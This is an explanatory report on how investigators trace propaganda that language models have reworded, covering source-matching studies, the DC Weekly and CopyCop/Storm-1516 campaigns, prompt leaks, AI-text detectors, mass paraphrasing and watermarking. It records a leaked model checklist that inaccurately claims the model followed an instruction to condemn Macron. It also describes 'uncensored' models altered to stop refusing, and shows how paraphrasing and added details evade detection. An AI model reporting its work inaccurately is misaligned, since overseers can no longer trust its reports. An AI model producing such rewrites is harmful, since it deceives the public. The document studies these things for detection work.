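To check that the gain depends on reused material, Guo and colleagues took 300 pairs from the 2025 PAN data and gradually replaced the copied part of the source with unrelated news text. Each word or word fragment of the reused text was on average about 18 per cent more probable when the whole source passage was present than when none of it was. For text that did not come from the source, the difference was only 1 or 2 per cent. The three language models they tried gave nearly the same result.

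A larger test used 6,791 pairs from the 2025 data to measure how well the new method detected whether the suspicious paper in each pair had reused anything from the other. The best version had a precision of 92 per cent and a recall of 97 per cent. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.94. About 70 per cent of the pairs contained reuse, so a program that flagged every pair would still have scored 0.83. Language models given only instructions in the style of *PlagBench* flagged almost every pair. The new method flagged about 20 per cent of the pairs without reuse, while a comparison of short character sequences flagged 39 per cent.

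On the 2026 papers, the method is used as a final step. Running a language model over every possible pair would take too long, so other programs first choose 1,000 candidates, and the gain then helps to reorder them. This raised the share of sources in the top ten from 86 to 90 per cent, and 96 per cent were in the top hundred. The first ten results also improved from 0.77 to 0.83 on nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for putting the most important sources near the top. These results are better than the competition winner's, but Guo and colleagues worked after the competition and with a slightly smaller collection of 86,822 papers.

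### False matches between reports of the same event

For propaganda, the most interesting test by Guo and colleagues uses 1,600 pairs of news articles, each pair about the same event. A cut-off on the average gain flagged 62.9 per cent of the pairs as reuse, and BM25 flagged 71.1 per cent, so neither would be much use for tracing a news story. They then trained a small classifier on each pair's average gain, median gain and share of words with a positive gain. It flagged only two of the 1,600 pairs, or 0.125 per cent.

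That is a very low rate, but a search repeats the comparison many times. If an investigator has one suspicious article and 1,000 candidate articles about the same event, none of them the source, the expected number of false sources is

1,000 × 0.00125 = 1.25

On average, each suspicious article would be matched to 1.25 sources that it never used. If the errors are independent, about 71 per cent of articles would have at least one false source. An investigator who checked 500 articles would collect about 625.

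Suppose the true source is also in the collection. On the scientific papers, the classifier found 83 per cent of the pairs with reuse. If it did as well on news, it would flag an average of 0.83 true sources and 1.25 false ones per article, so only about 40 per cent of the flagged articles would be real sources. The odds calculation used for Vishnu gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.83 ÷ 0.00125, or about 660, which is strong evidence. But each candidate starts with odds of about 1 to 1,000, so a flag raises them to only 0.66 to 1.

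The rate of 0.125 per cent comes from only two cases in 1,600, so the real rate could be higher or lower. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.45 per cent, and the upper figure would give 4.5 false sources per article. Guo and colleagues call the rate a proxy because nobody had checked whether one article in a pair had copied from the other. The two flagged pairs might be real cases of copying, and the classifier might have missed others.

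A bigger problem is the classifier's training data. All 6,400 pairs of news articles were labelled "no reuse", and every example of reuse came from scientific papers. The classifier could therefore have succeeded partly by learning to tell news from science. Its results on scientific papers are consistent with this. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged 167 of the 404 scientific pairs without reuse, or 41 per cent. Its F1 score on all the scientific pairs was 0.83, no better than flagging every pair. The classifier rarely flags news articles wrongly, but the test does not show whether it would recognise a news article that a model had copied.

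Checking only ten candidates would reduce the number of false sources to 0.0125 per article at the same rate. But a search picks the ten articles most similar to the suspicious one, and the classifier probably makes more mistakes on those than on ordinary pairs about the same event.

### News articles that models had reworded

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested reworded news using 200 English news articles. They had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite every article as a different newspaper might, keeping every fact, name and number.

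The first program tested compares five-word sequences using MinHash. When articles were edited as a newspaper edits agency copy, by removing the credit and the first line and cutting the last 30 per cent, the program linked 92 per cent of them to their originals. It linked none of the 200 rewrites by any of the three models. A typical rewrite had a similarity score between 0.04 and 0.06, far below the program's cut-off of 0.6.

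Metales and colleagues then compared the names, dates, amounts and quotations in the two articles, and ignored the rest of the wording. Their measure, which they call novelty, is the share of these items in the later article that do not appear in the earlier one:

novelty = items only in the later article ÷ all items in the later article

The program treats a novelty score below 0.4 as a sign of copying. An independent reporter usually speaks to another witness or gets another figure, which raises the score. In this test, the program caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites, 90 per cent of Gemini's and 81 per cent of Llama's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had labelled as independent reports of the same event.

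Embedding models caught between 46 and 75 per cent of phi4's rewrites when Metales and colleagues set the cut-off to let them flag 5 per cent of a set of comparison articles. Independent reports of an event were almost as close in meaning to the original as the rewrites were, a weakness of embeddings that Kuntur and colleagues had also found. The advantage of names and numbers is smaller when methods are judged by how often they score a rewrite above an independent report. The best embedding model and a simple method that weights rare words did about as well on that measure, so part of the difference comes from the choice of cut-off.

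The novelty measure is fairly easy to evade. Suppose an article has ten names and numbers. If a rewrite keeps all ten and adds four invented ones, its novelty is 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29, and the program still catches it. If it keeps only five and adds the same four, its novelty is 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44, and the program misses it. When phi4 was told to add three or four plausible details, the share of rewrites that the program caught fell from 91 to 74 per cent. Metales and colleagues did not test a rewriter that replaces names, but a propagandist who changed the country and the enemy would replace items that the program compares. The program also cannot distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied".

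Journalists reuse text differently from the models in this test, which changed nearly all the wording but kept the facts. The researchers had also labelled 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source, such as an agency report or a press release. The novelty measure detected only 17 per cent of these, because journalists add names and figures of their own. Comparing plain word sequences separated these pairs from independent reports better than any other method, since some journalists had left long passages unchanged. A search for reworded propaganda therefore needs both methods, because it will not be clear at the start whether a person or a program did the rewording.

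An operator who produces many versions of one story gives the investigator more chances to trace it, though the chances are not independent. Metales and colleagues had phi4 write ten versions of each of 20 articles. The program linked all ten versions of 17 articles and missed some versions of the other three, so some stories seem hard to trace however often a model rewrites them.

### How far the results apply to propaganda

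None of these tests used short social media posts. The best programs in 2026 relied on having many sentences to search for. A scientific paper of several thousand words has a hundred or more, while a post may have two. Metales and colleagues used shorter texts than PAN did, but their articles still had at least 1,500 characters, several times the length of a typical post.

Rare words are also less helpful for tracing propaganda. In physics, a rare term can point to a handful of papers, but in political writing the rare words are mostly the names of politicians, places and organisations, which appear in everything written about the same affair. A sentence about corrupt elites who have betrayed the nation may contain no rare words. An operator can also tell a model to remove unusual comparisons like Joly's Vishnu without weakening the message.

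In all these tests, the models' instructions made the sources somewhat easier to trace. In PAN's controlled test the models were told not to invent results, and in the news test they had to keep every name and number. A propagandist has no reason to ask for either. The models were also older or smaller than the best now available, but better models wouldn't necessarily leave fewer traces. In 2026 the programs did better on papers by GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 than on papers by two smaller models, which seem to have kept less from their sources.

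Another difference is that every paper in PAN's 2026 test came from sources in the collection, so a program could always return its best guesses and never had to decide that there was no source. Bevendorff and colleagues had planned to include authentic papers, for which the right answer would be "none", and texts from medicine, the humanities and the social sciences, but the published test has neither. Two-thirds of its 200 papers drew on physics. An investigator often has to start by asking whether the collection contains a source at all, which the test did not cover.

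There is even less evidence on translated propaganda. PAN and Metales and colleagues worked in English, and Guo and colleagues say that their method still needs testing in other languages. Kuntur and colleagues compared news agency articles across languages, but human editors had written the articles, and nobody knew for certain which reports they had used. Only 4.4 per cent of the matches linked one sentence to just one other. In most cases, several sentences matched several others. The editors may have merged and split their material, or the program may have matched too freely. When the researchers checked the sentences with the most matches, they found standard phrasing for closely related events instead of copying. Political slogans would probably produce similar false matches.

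The results apply best when an investigator already suspects a particular source. Suppose a website seems to be rewriting one newspaper's reports. The newspaper's reports from the same days form a small and nearly complete candidate corpus, and the rewrites may well keep names and numbers, because the site's operators want it to pass for a news outlet. If each event has 20 candidate reports and the novelty measure wrongly flags 1 per cent of independent ones, it will produce about one false match for every five articles. A single match would therefore prove little. But if article after article matched a report the newspaper had published a few hours earlier, and other newspapers' reports of the same events did not match, coincidence would soon become an unlikely explanation.

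## What investigators found in real AI-assisted propaganda campaigns

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, comes close to this favourable case because it took its news from only a few sources. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, reported that the site belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what changed when the site's operators began to use a language model.

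The operators used an off-the-shelf design, invented the journalists and filled the pages with news copied from other outlets. The copied news made the site look genuine when they published more than a dozen made-up stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Source-matching could show that the operators had copied the news, but it could not find a genuine report behind the yacht story, because there was none.

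### From copying to rewriting

The researchers used an interface in the site's publishing software to download every post since June 2021, before the BBC's report gave the operators a reason to delete anything. The software numbers posts automatically and the numbers had few gaps, so the record seems nearly complete. The study covers the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

Until 20 September 2023, the researchers could trace every story word for word to a small group of websites, mostly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had usually changed little except the original outlet's name, which they replaced with their own. From that date the wording was different, and searches for snippets of the new articles found nothing. But the researchers could still often find an original that another outlet had published the same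 day, with the same facts, people, quotations, and pictures or videos.

Metales and colleagues later saw the same pattern in their controlled test. In a real campaign, though, nobody has a list of correct matches to check against. Wack and colleagues report only that they could "often" match stories, so we can't tell how many they missed. Some unmatched stories may have come from outlets that nobody checked, because when the operators changed their method, they also changed their sources and now took most stories from Fox News and Russian state media.

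One article from the first day contained a disclaimer that it "has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and did not necessarily reflect the positions of Fox News. This is a prompt leak, which is part of a model's instructions, or its comment on them, published by mistake. The disclaimer showed that the operators had used a model to reword a Fox News article. It is weaker evidence of which model they used, since language models often output the wrong name or version for themselves.

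### More articles on more subjects

After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier, busier period. Wack and colleagues used that period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the effect. They cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the size of their staff.

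Other leaks showed that the model also graded possible stories. It gave 75 points each to a Fox News report on alleged abuses by the US tax authority and a story about a threat to police officers, with a note that the threat might not have global implications. The operators presumably used these scores to choose what to publish.

The range of subjects grew too. To measure it, Wack and colleagues had a program divide each article among 28 topics and calculated the entropy, which is 0 if an article has a single topic and rises as it mixes more of them:

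H = −Σ p × log p

Here *p* is the share of the article that belongs to each topic. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. It measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site with 28 articles, each entirely on a different topic, would average 0 despite its wide range. The change in sources and a second program give better evidence that the site's range grew. Between June and October, the second program's average score for whether an article mentioned guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and its score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. War reporting from Ukraine and Israel did not fully explain the increase. A wider range of subjects gives investigators more outlets to search.

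Wack and colleagues tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 American adults. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main point. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and people found the site equally credible in both periods. Because the survey compared different articles, it does not show how rewording affects any one article.

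### File names and photographs

The operators soon had more websites. The security company Recorded Future called the network CopyCop and linked it to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia. Dougan said the new sites were his but denied they were part of a Russian operation. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes twelve sites, most of which posed as American, British or French news outlets. By March 2024 they had published over 19,000 articles, not counting DC Weekly's.

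Investigators found some of the sources through the names of image files. A fake newspaper called *The Boston Times* used pictures whose Cyrillic file names matched headlines on gazeta.ru, a Russian news site. The operators had translated and reworded the articles but had not renamed the pictures. When investigators checked pictures from other major outlets, the text beside them almost always came from the same article. The word "Joli" on the spine of Mr. X.'s book was a similar clue in 1921, because it also identified the source without being part of the text.

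In one case the material had apparently gone from English into Russian and back. In March 2024 the fake *Miami Chronicle* ran a story on the failure of NATO weapons in Ukraine and credited *The National Interest*, an American magazine. The text came from gazeta.ru, and a note at the end said the summary "has been done in a conservative tone, as requested by the user". Someone who searched only in English might have found the magazine but missed the Russian site in between, much as a reader of Joly could find the real Machiavelli and miss de Maistre.

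More than 90 articles on a fake British site contained the same instruction to rewrite the article from a conservative standpoint against President Macron's "liberal policies". The instruction did not name a source, but all these articles came from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde. Recorded Future thinks the operators wrote a separate prompt for each source. Each site also posted on an hourly schedule, which suggests that a program published the articles, often without anyone reading them first.

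The company published these findings on 9 May 2024. Over the next three days the operators registered 120 new domain names, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). They moved most of the network to American servers and stopped using the visitor-counting service that had helped investigators connect the old sites. The new articles also contained fewer traces of a language model.

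But the operators still did not rename the pictures. On 17 May, two of the new sites used an image whose file name contained a complete 16-word headline from the previous day's *Epoch Times*, a conservative American newspaper. The story was about a senator's warning of a terrorist threat. The sites had given it different headlines and text, so a search for shared wording might not have connected them with each other, let alone with the *Epoch Times*.

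A shared photograph is weaker evidence than that file name. Agencies sell the same picture to many newspapers, so two outlets covering a senator's speech may well both buy it, but they are very unlikely to give it the same 16-word name independently. The file name only shows where the picture came from, but the matching subject and date make it hard to believe that the operators took the text from somewhere else.

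### Ten instructions left in a French article

In France, the CopyCop sites serve a larger operation that Microsoft named Storm-1516. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, examined 77 Storm-1516 campaigns in a report for the SGDSN, the government's defence and security secretariat. The campaigns mostly use faked or staged videos, which are published through CopyCop and other channels. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) blamed Russia for the campaigns on the day the report came out. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), which treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as one network, lists 141 new French sites from the first half of that year.

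As on DC Weekly, most of the articles serve to make a few false stories believable. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* describes a story linking Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The operators published it under the name and photograph of a real reporter, whose name they had already put on 91 fake articles. The story had over a million views by the time the site went offline later that day.

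*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) describes PROPAGIA, a collection of 2,646 French articles that 84 of these sites published between December 2024 and December 2025. The researchers compared it with 2,385 articles by journalists at SIPA Ouest-France, a large French press group. PROPAGIA is not a random sample, because the sites were already disappearing and the researchers saved whatever was still online.

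They used a language model to search the articles for prompt leaks and found them on 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the leak was a model-written comment on the task. In 81, mostly on one site, it was text presenting the model as an expert, often with "over 30 years of experience". Another 42 contained stray English. This last group is less convincing because one example, an invitation to subscribe to new posts by email, may have come from the site's blogging software. Nobody checked the findings against human judgements, and the researchers call their numbers approximate.

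Together, these leaks affect 238 articles, or 9 per cent, but 60 per cent of the sites have at least one leak among their collected articles. A reader is therefore much more likely to find a leak by reading all of a site's collected articles than by reading just one.

The most informative leak is a checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, Epstein's associate, in which the model listed its ten instructions and marked whether it had followed each one. The operators had told it to extract the article, rewrite it in French and make it different while keeping its essence and characters. It had to leave out other media, condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them. It also had to speak well of Putin and avoid naming people who were not in the original.

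The instruction to leave out other media was presumably meant to hide where the material came from. But the model's output included a note that it had removed references to Le Point, Britannica, Green Matters and Qactus, and this note appeared on the published page. The original article mentioned these outlets and may not have come from any of them, but they are a good place to start a search.

The checklist is better evidence of what the operators wanted than of what the model did. It includes a claim that the article condemns Macron, with the words "we firmly oppose" quoted as proof. In the article, those words introduce a sentence against conspiracy theories, and Macron is not named anywhere below the checklist.

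The article also contains a leftover of the kind that helped expose the Protocols. It twice refers to "this document", once to object that Robert Maxwell's role is less clear than the document suggests. Readers of the site had no such document. The model was apparently responding to the text in its prompt, and its response stayed in the article, just as Montesquieu's reply about Vishnu stayed in the Protocols after the forger removed Montesquieu as a speaker.

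Icard and colleagues reprint this article with a warning because it contains antisemitic conspiracy motifs. The article repeats claims that the Israeli intelligence service Mossad and a "Jewish agent" belong to a hidden network of global power, and keeps adding that nobody should blame all Jews. The theme recalls the Protocols, but it is far too common to be evidence of copying. According to the checklist, the original already dealt with a supposed global network run by the CIA and Mossad, so the theme came from the prompt. It is unknown where the original's writer got it.

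### Repeated sentences and missing quotations

Icard and colleagues used embeddings to find newspaper articles on subjects similar to those in the PROPAGIA articles, so that the two collections would be comparable. They did not match the PROPAGIA articles to their sources, but they measured how much the articles in each collection repeated each other. After they removed exact duplicates, nearly 10 per cent of the PROPAGIA articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5 per cent of the newspaper articles.

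Icard and colleagues treat this repetition as further evidence of automatic writing, but it may be better evidence of copying between the sites. If a model rewrites one article twice, the two versions usually have few identical sentences, so the operators may have reposted finished articles with small changes. Either way, the repetition can help link sites to one another but does not show where the material first came from.

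The PROPAGIA articles contained fewer of the details that linked DC Weekly's stories to their originals, which makes source-matching harder. They named fewer people, places and organisations than the newspaper articles did, and 11 per cent of their sentences contained a quotation, against 32 per cent in the newspapers. The study compared the propaganda with newspaper articles other than its originals, so it cannot show that the model removed quotations. But a model that follows an instruction to leave out other media would probably drop some, since newspapers often quote what someone told another outlet.

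### Which model wrote the French articles?

Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop's operators were probably running a version of Llama 3, a model that anyone can download from Meta, on their own servers. Output leaked in February 2025 listed the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, meaning one altered so that it no longer refuses requests. He later showed a French television crew a script for running models locally.

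The company named the two most popular uncensored versions of Llama 3 as the most likely candidates. This is a reasonable guess, but popularity is weak evidence of what one operator chose. The date does not quite fit either, since the company gives March 2023 for the Llama model, though it notes that models can be slightly wrong about this date when asked.

Icard and colleagues tested the conclusion with RAIDAR, a method that relies on language models making fewer changes to machine-written text than to human-written text when they are asked to improve it. They had seven models rewrite every article in both collections, using seven different instructions, such as to polish the text or make it more fluent. They then measured how similar each rewrite was to the original:

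similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. If it takes 300 edits to turn a 1,000-character article into a rewrite of the same length, the similarity is 0.7.

If a Llama 3 model had written the propaganda, Llama 3 models should change it less than they change the newspaper articles. All three Llama models in the test changed it less. So did two models that nobody had suspected, one by the French company Mistral and one built on a Mistral model, and the difference was largest for Mistral's own model. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the articles, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no clear difference.

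Icard and colleagues take this as support for Llama 3's involvement and a sign that Mistral models may also have been involved. On its own, the test doesn't favor Llama over Mistral. The two collections also differ in subject, style and number of quotations, any of which could affect how much a model changes a text. A stronger test would include French articles that each model is known to have written, along with propaganda written by people.

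Whether the operators run their own model affects tracing. A company that provides a model over the internet can keep the prompts, including any article a user pastes in. If the operators run the model on their own server, only they have that record. Dougan also said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train a model on. If he got them, some of TASS's phrases could reach the websites through training instead of a prompt.

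### Has anyone caught a model reworking old propaganda?

Most cases so far involve news that was no more than a day old. Some of it was already propaganda, such as the recent RT articles that CopyCop reworded. The forger of the Protocols, by contrast, used a book that was almost forty years old.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps internet companies deal with terrorist material, calls the modern equivalent "variant recycling", which means using AI to rework old propaganda so that it escapes detection. In February 2026 the defence magazine ADF (2026) still described this as something terrorists "could" do.

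Supporters of the Islamic State reuse its old material. *Coordinating through Chaos* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), followed hundreds of accounts on Facebook, TikTok and Instagram, and channels on messaging services. According to 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026), the researchers found supporters adapting old content to new platforms and using AI to make new videos of dead leaders. ISD's *As platforms pull back moderation Islamic State contents grows in reach* (2026) describes other supporters restaging well-known Islamic State videos with characters from the game Roblox and imitating the original narrator's way of speaking. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found AI-made cartoons of fruit and vegetables in which some scenes, such as one of a carrot blowing up a potato, seem to copy official Islamic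 State videos.

These examples are videos rather than texts, and the game videos can be made without AI. Their makers have little reason to hide the source, because the imitation only works if viewers recognise the original. The forger of the Protocols, by contrast, needed readers not to recognise Joly's book.

Storm-1516 recycles older ideas in a looser sense. Of the 77 campaigns that VIGINUM studied, 35 aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, using themes that the Russian government had used since 2014 or adapting them to current events. Fourteen campaigns accused Zelensky or people close to him of spending Western aid on luxuries, including a casino in Cyprus and Hitler's mountain retreat. VIGINUM traced these themes, but a recurring theme does not show that a model reworded a particular older text.

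Well-documented cases of a model rewording an old propaganda text are therefore scarce. Their scarcity is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because such cases would be harder to find than reworded news. An investigator who suspects that a site copies the news can search reports from the same day and compare the pictures. If an article rewords a pamphlet from the 1930s, its date doesn't help locate the source, there is probably no picture to compare, and the only copy of the pamphlet may be in a library that has not scanned it.

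Companies that run commercial models may be better placed because they can see the prompts. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from 2024 and 2025 in which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft describe state-backed misuse of their models. However, the companies decide which cases to publish.

### Clues in the text and mistakes around it

| Clue | What it led to | Why it was still there |
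|---|---|---|
| Facts, people and quotations | The source article | The model kept them |
| Day of publication | A short list of possible sources | The operators wanted fresh news |
| Photograph or video | The source article | The operators reused it |
| Name of the image file | The source's headline | Mistake |
| Prompt leak | The use of a model, and sometimes an outlet | Mistake |
| Shared servers and visitor-counting service | Other sites in the network | Mistake or convenience |

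In 1921 nearly all the useful evidence was in the text. In the recent cases the original phrases were gone, and none of the studies tested whether the order of the argument had survived. The facts and quotations that remained were less distinctive than the Protocols' reference to Vishnu, so investigators relied much more on pictures, dates and mistakes.

Operators could easily avoid most of these mistakes. A short program can rename image files, and another can check articles for leaks before publication. Icard and colleagues checked for leaks with a model that anyone can download. CopyCop left fewer traces for a while after its exposure in 2024, but leaks were common again in 2025. Recorded Future suggests that the leaks returned because CopyCop used uncensored models, which can be worse at following instructions.

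The facts are harder to remove because a fake news site needs its filler to resemble real news, but a model can add false details to them. Quelle and colleagues asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the original claim more harmful, while Mistral's small Ministral models did so in more than 60 per cent of their answers by inventing details.

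### Campaigns that nobody caught

These studies cover only campaigns that somebody noticed, so mistakes may look more common than they are. Suppose 100 campaigns make obvious mistakes and 100 don't, and investigators catch 80 of the first group but only 5 of the second. Then 80 of the 85 known campaigns, or 94 per cent, would have made obvious mistakes, compared with half of all campaigns.

The DC Weekly study is the simplest example of this problem, since it covers one site whose operators had left their whole archive open to download. Recorded Future began with known sites and looked for others that shared their servers, registration patterns or images. That works well for finding the rest of a network, but it would miss a separate operator who shared none of these. Quelle and colleagues' monitoring system collects about a million items a week, all from outlets and accounts with known links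 to the three states.

Icard and colleagues also started from known sites, using lists from VIGINUM and Recorded Future. Investigators had found many of those sites through their servers and registrations, so the 34 sites without a leak could still be included. Someone who came across only one of those 34 sites would have had no leak to use as evidence. The study does not show how many of the articles on them could have been traced from their text.

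Sometimes the first evidence of a campaign comes from a leak rather than from published texts. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that, according to the documents, GoLaxy used a DeepSeek model to create fake people who adapted their messages to different audiences in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The company denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. If the documents are genuine, the company designed its posts to avoid detection.

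## Detecting machine authorship and tracing text through the model that wrote it

On DC Weekly, a disclaimer left in by mistake showed that a language model had reworded the news. Without such a mistake, investigators can look for signs of machine writing, which requires only the text. They can also check for a watermark, ask the model's developer to search its records, or search the model's training data, but these three methods require the developer's help.

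### Perplexity and trained classifiers

Many AI-text detectors measure perplexity, which is how hard a language model finds it to predict a text. It uses the same kind of word-by-word probabilities as Guo and colleagues' method. For a text of N words:

perplexity = exp [ −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(word | the words before) ]

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the words of a three-word text. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Language models tend to write words to which language models assign high probabilities, so a low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text.

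People write predictable text too, such as form letters and slogans. A text that appears often in a model's training data is also easy for that model to predict, whoever wrote it. A word-for-word copy of the Protocols could therefore look machine-written.

A trained classifier instead learns which features best separate human from machine writing, using thousands of texts labelled "human" or "machine". PAN's 2026 competition offered both kinds of detector as baselines. Its data came from essays, news and fiction, and the models had to imitate a particular human author. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) reports that a simple classifier that counts words and gives rare ones more weight scored 0.996 on the validation data, while Binoculars, a detector based on perplexity, scored 0.918. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like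 than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Even the better result includes a fair number of false accusations. In PAN's sample output, which repeats this classifier's main scores, the classifier caught 2,285 of 2,312 machine texts and wrongly flagged 66 of 1,277 human ones, or about 5 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 articles on a website were machine-written, a detector with these error rates would flag about 99 of them and 47 of the 900 human-written ones, so roughly a third of the flagged articles would have been written by people.

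Validation data also resembles the data a classifier learned from. PAN planned to include new models and unknown disguises in its final test, because detectors often do much worse on those. The best-known early demonstration came in 2023, when Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues used a paraphrasing program called DIPPER to reword text written by language models. DetectGPT, a detector that relies on word probabilities, caught 70.3 per cent of the original texts and 4.6 per cent of the reworded ones, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human texts.

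Commercial detectors have improved since then. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared several and found that the best, Pangram, made very few mistakes on passages of medium length or longer. Short texts were harder to classify. However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes detectors that work without a watermark as not yet "mature enough" to meet the law's requirements.

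### Rewording the same post hundreds of times

Propagandists often want many versions of one message, but until recently they usually posted the same text from many accounts, a tactic known as "CopyPasta". Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested what happens when a model rewords each copy, and called the result "AIPasta".

They began with about 690,000 Twitter posts from two American disinformation campaigns. #StopTheSteal claimed that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election, and #Plandemic claimed that an elite was using Covid-19 for profit and power. To find the copied messages, they turned the posts into embeddings, linked any two with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and grouped the linked posts. This produced 14,213 campaign posts for #StopTheSteal and 11,905 for #Plandemic. They then had gpt-3.5-turbo,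 the model behind ChatGPT at the time of its release, write ten rewordings of a post at a time.

Lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was 44 per cent higher in the rewordings than in the copies. That figure exaggerates the difference, because each exact copy in a set of posts adds to the total without adding a new word. Similarity in meaning fell by only about 7 per cent.

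Dash and colleagues next gave both kinds of post to five detectors. The originals date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so it is fairly safe to treat them as human writing. These are the results for #StopTheSteal, and those for #Plandemic were similar:

| Detector | Copied posts recognised as human | Rewordings recognised as machine-written | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 49% | 53% | 51% |
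| RoBERTa-MPU | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 45% | 55% |
| MAGE | 50% | 62% | 56% |
| PPL | 97% | 30% | 64% |

Random guessing would average 50 per cent. Dash and colleagues conclude that existing detectors cannot distinguish the rewordings from human text, which is about right for four of the five detectors. RoBERTa-MPU, for example, labels almost all human posts correctly only because it labels nearly everything as human.

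PPL, which uses perplexity, did better than its average suggests. It flagged 30.4 per cent of the rewordings and 3.4 per cent of the human posts, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 9. That is nearly as high as the invented ratio for Sulla, and both are weak evidence on their own. But an investigator who suspects a whole network of accounts can test many posts. Among 200 posts, PPL would flag about 61 if a model had reworded them and about 7 if people had written them. The real difference would be less reliable, because PPL may flag all the rewordings of one message or miss them all. The difference might also disappear with newer models. When Dash and colleagues measured perplexity themselves with GPT-2-XL, an old model, the scores for the two kinds of post almost completely overlapped.

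The researchers also tested whether the rewordings persuade people. On 31 May and 1 June 2024, they showed each of 1,200 American adults either copied posts, reworded posts or unrelated ones. In the first two groups, seven of the ten posts repeated the campaign's message.

Neither rewordings nor exact copies significantly increased belief in the false claims across all participants. Compared with the control group, people who saw the rewordings thought that slightly more of the public agreed with the campaign's broad message, by an estimated 1.7 points. The estimated increase for exact copies was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two increases was not significant either, so the study doesn't show that rewording works better than copying on this measure.

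The results for sharing were similar. Exact copies made people less willing to share a post and rewordings did not, but the difference between the two fell just short of statistical significance. People still recognized that the reworded posts were meant to persuade, rating their persuasive intent at 5.2 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.1 for the copies.

The clearest effect on belief came from an unplanned analysis. Seeing rewordings instead of control posts increased belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats (P = 0.046). The researchers looked at several outcomes and divided the participants in two ways, so one result just below 0.05 could easily be chance.

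Dash and colleagues think their experiment shows the minimum effect, because real campaigns can repeat a message for weeks. That may be true, but few people see a feed where seven posts in ten push the same claim. The stronger finding is that it took only a small, now outdated model to produce endless versions of a message. These versions persuaded people about as well as copies did, and most of the detectors could not recognise them.

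### How a watermark gets into a text

Bevendorff and colleagues say that many AI companies now watermark their models' output because detectors have limits. The company adds a pattern that it can later test for, so a watermark does not depend on machines having a recognisable style.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains watermarking with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which. With a watermark, that number comes from a secret key combined with the last few words. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation later and check whether the text matches the result.

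Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In a simplified example with invented probabilities, "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to be the next word. The model draws two candidates at random, so it may draw the same word twice. A secret key and the preceding words determine whether each word gets a 0 or a 1, and the result looks random to anyone without the key. If the candidates have different numbers, the one with the 1 is chosen. Otherwise the choice is random.

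Suppose "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" has a 0. The model then writes "grey" only if it drew "grey" twice, which happens a quarter of the time. After different words the numbers may be the other way round, so over many sentences each word still appears half the time and a reader notices nothing. But the chosen word has a 1 in 62.5 per cent of these choices:

P(1) = P(both words have a 1) + P(only one has a 1) × ¾ = ¼ + ½ × ¾ = 0.625

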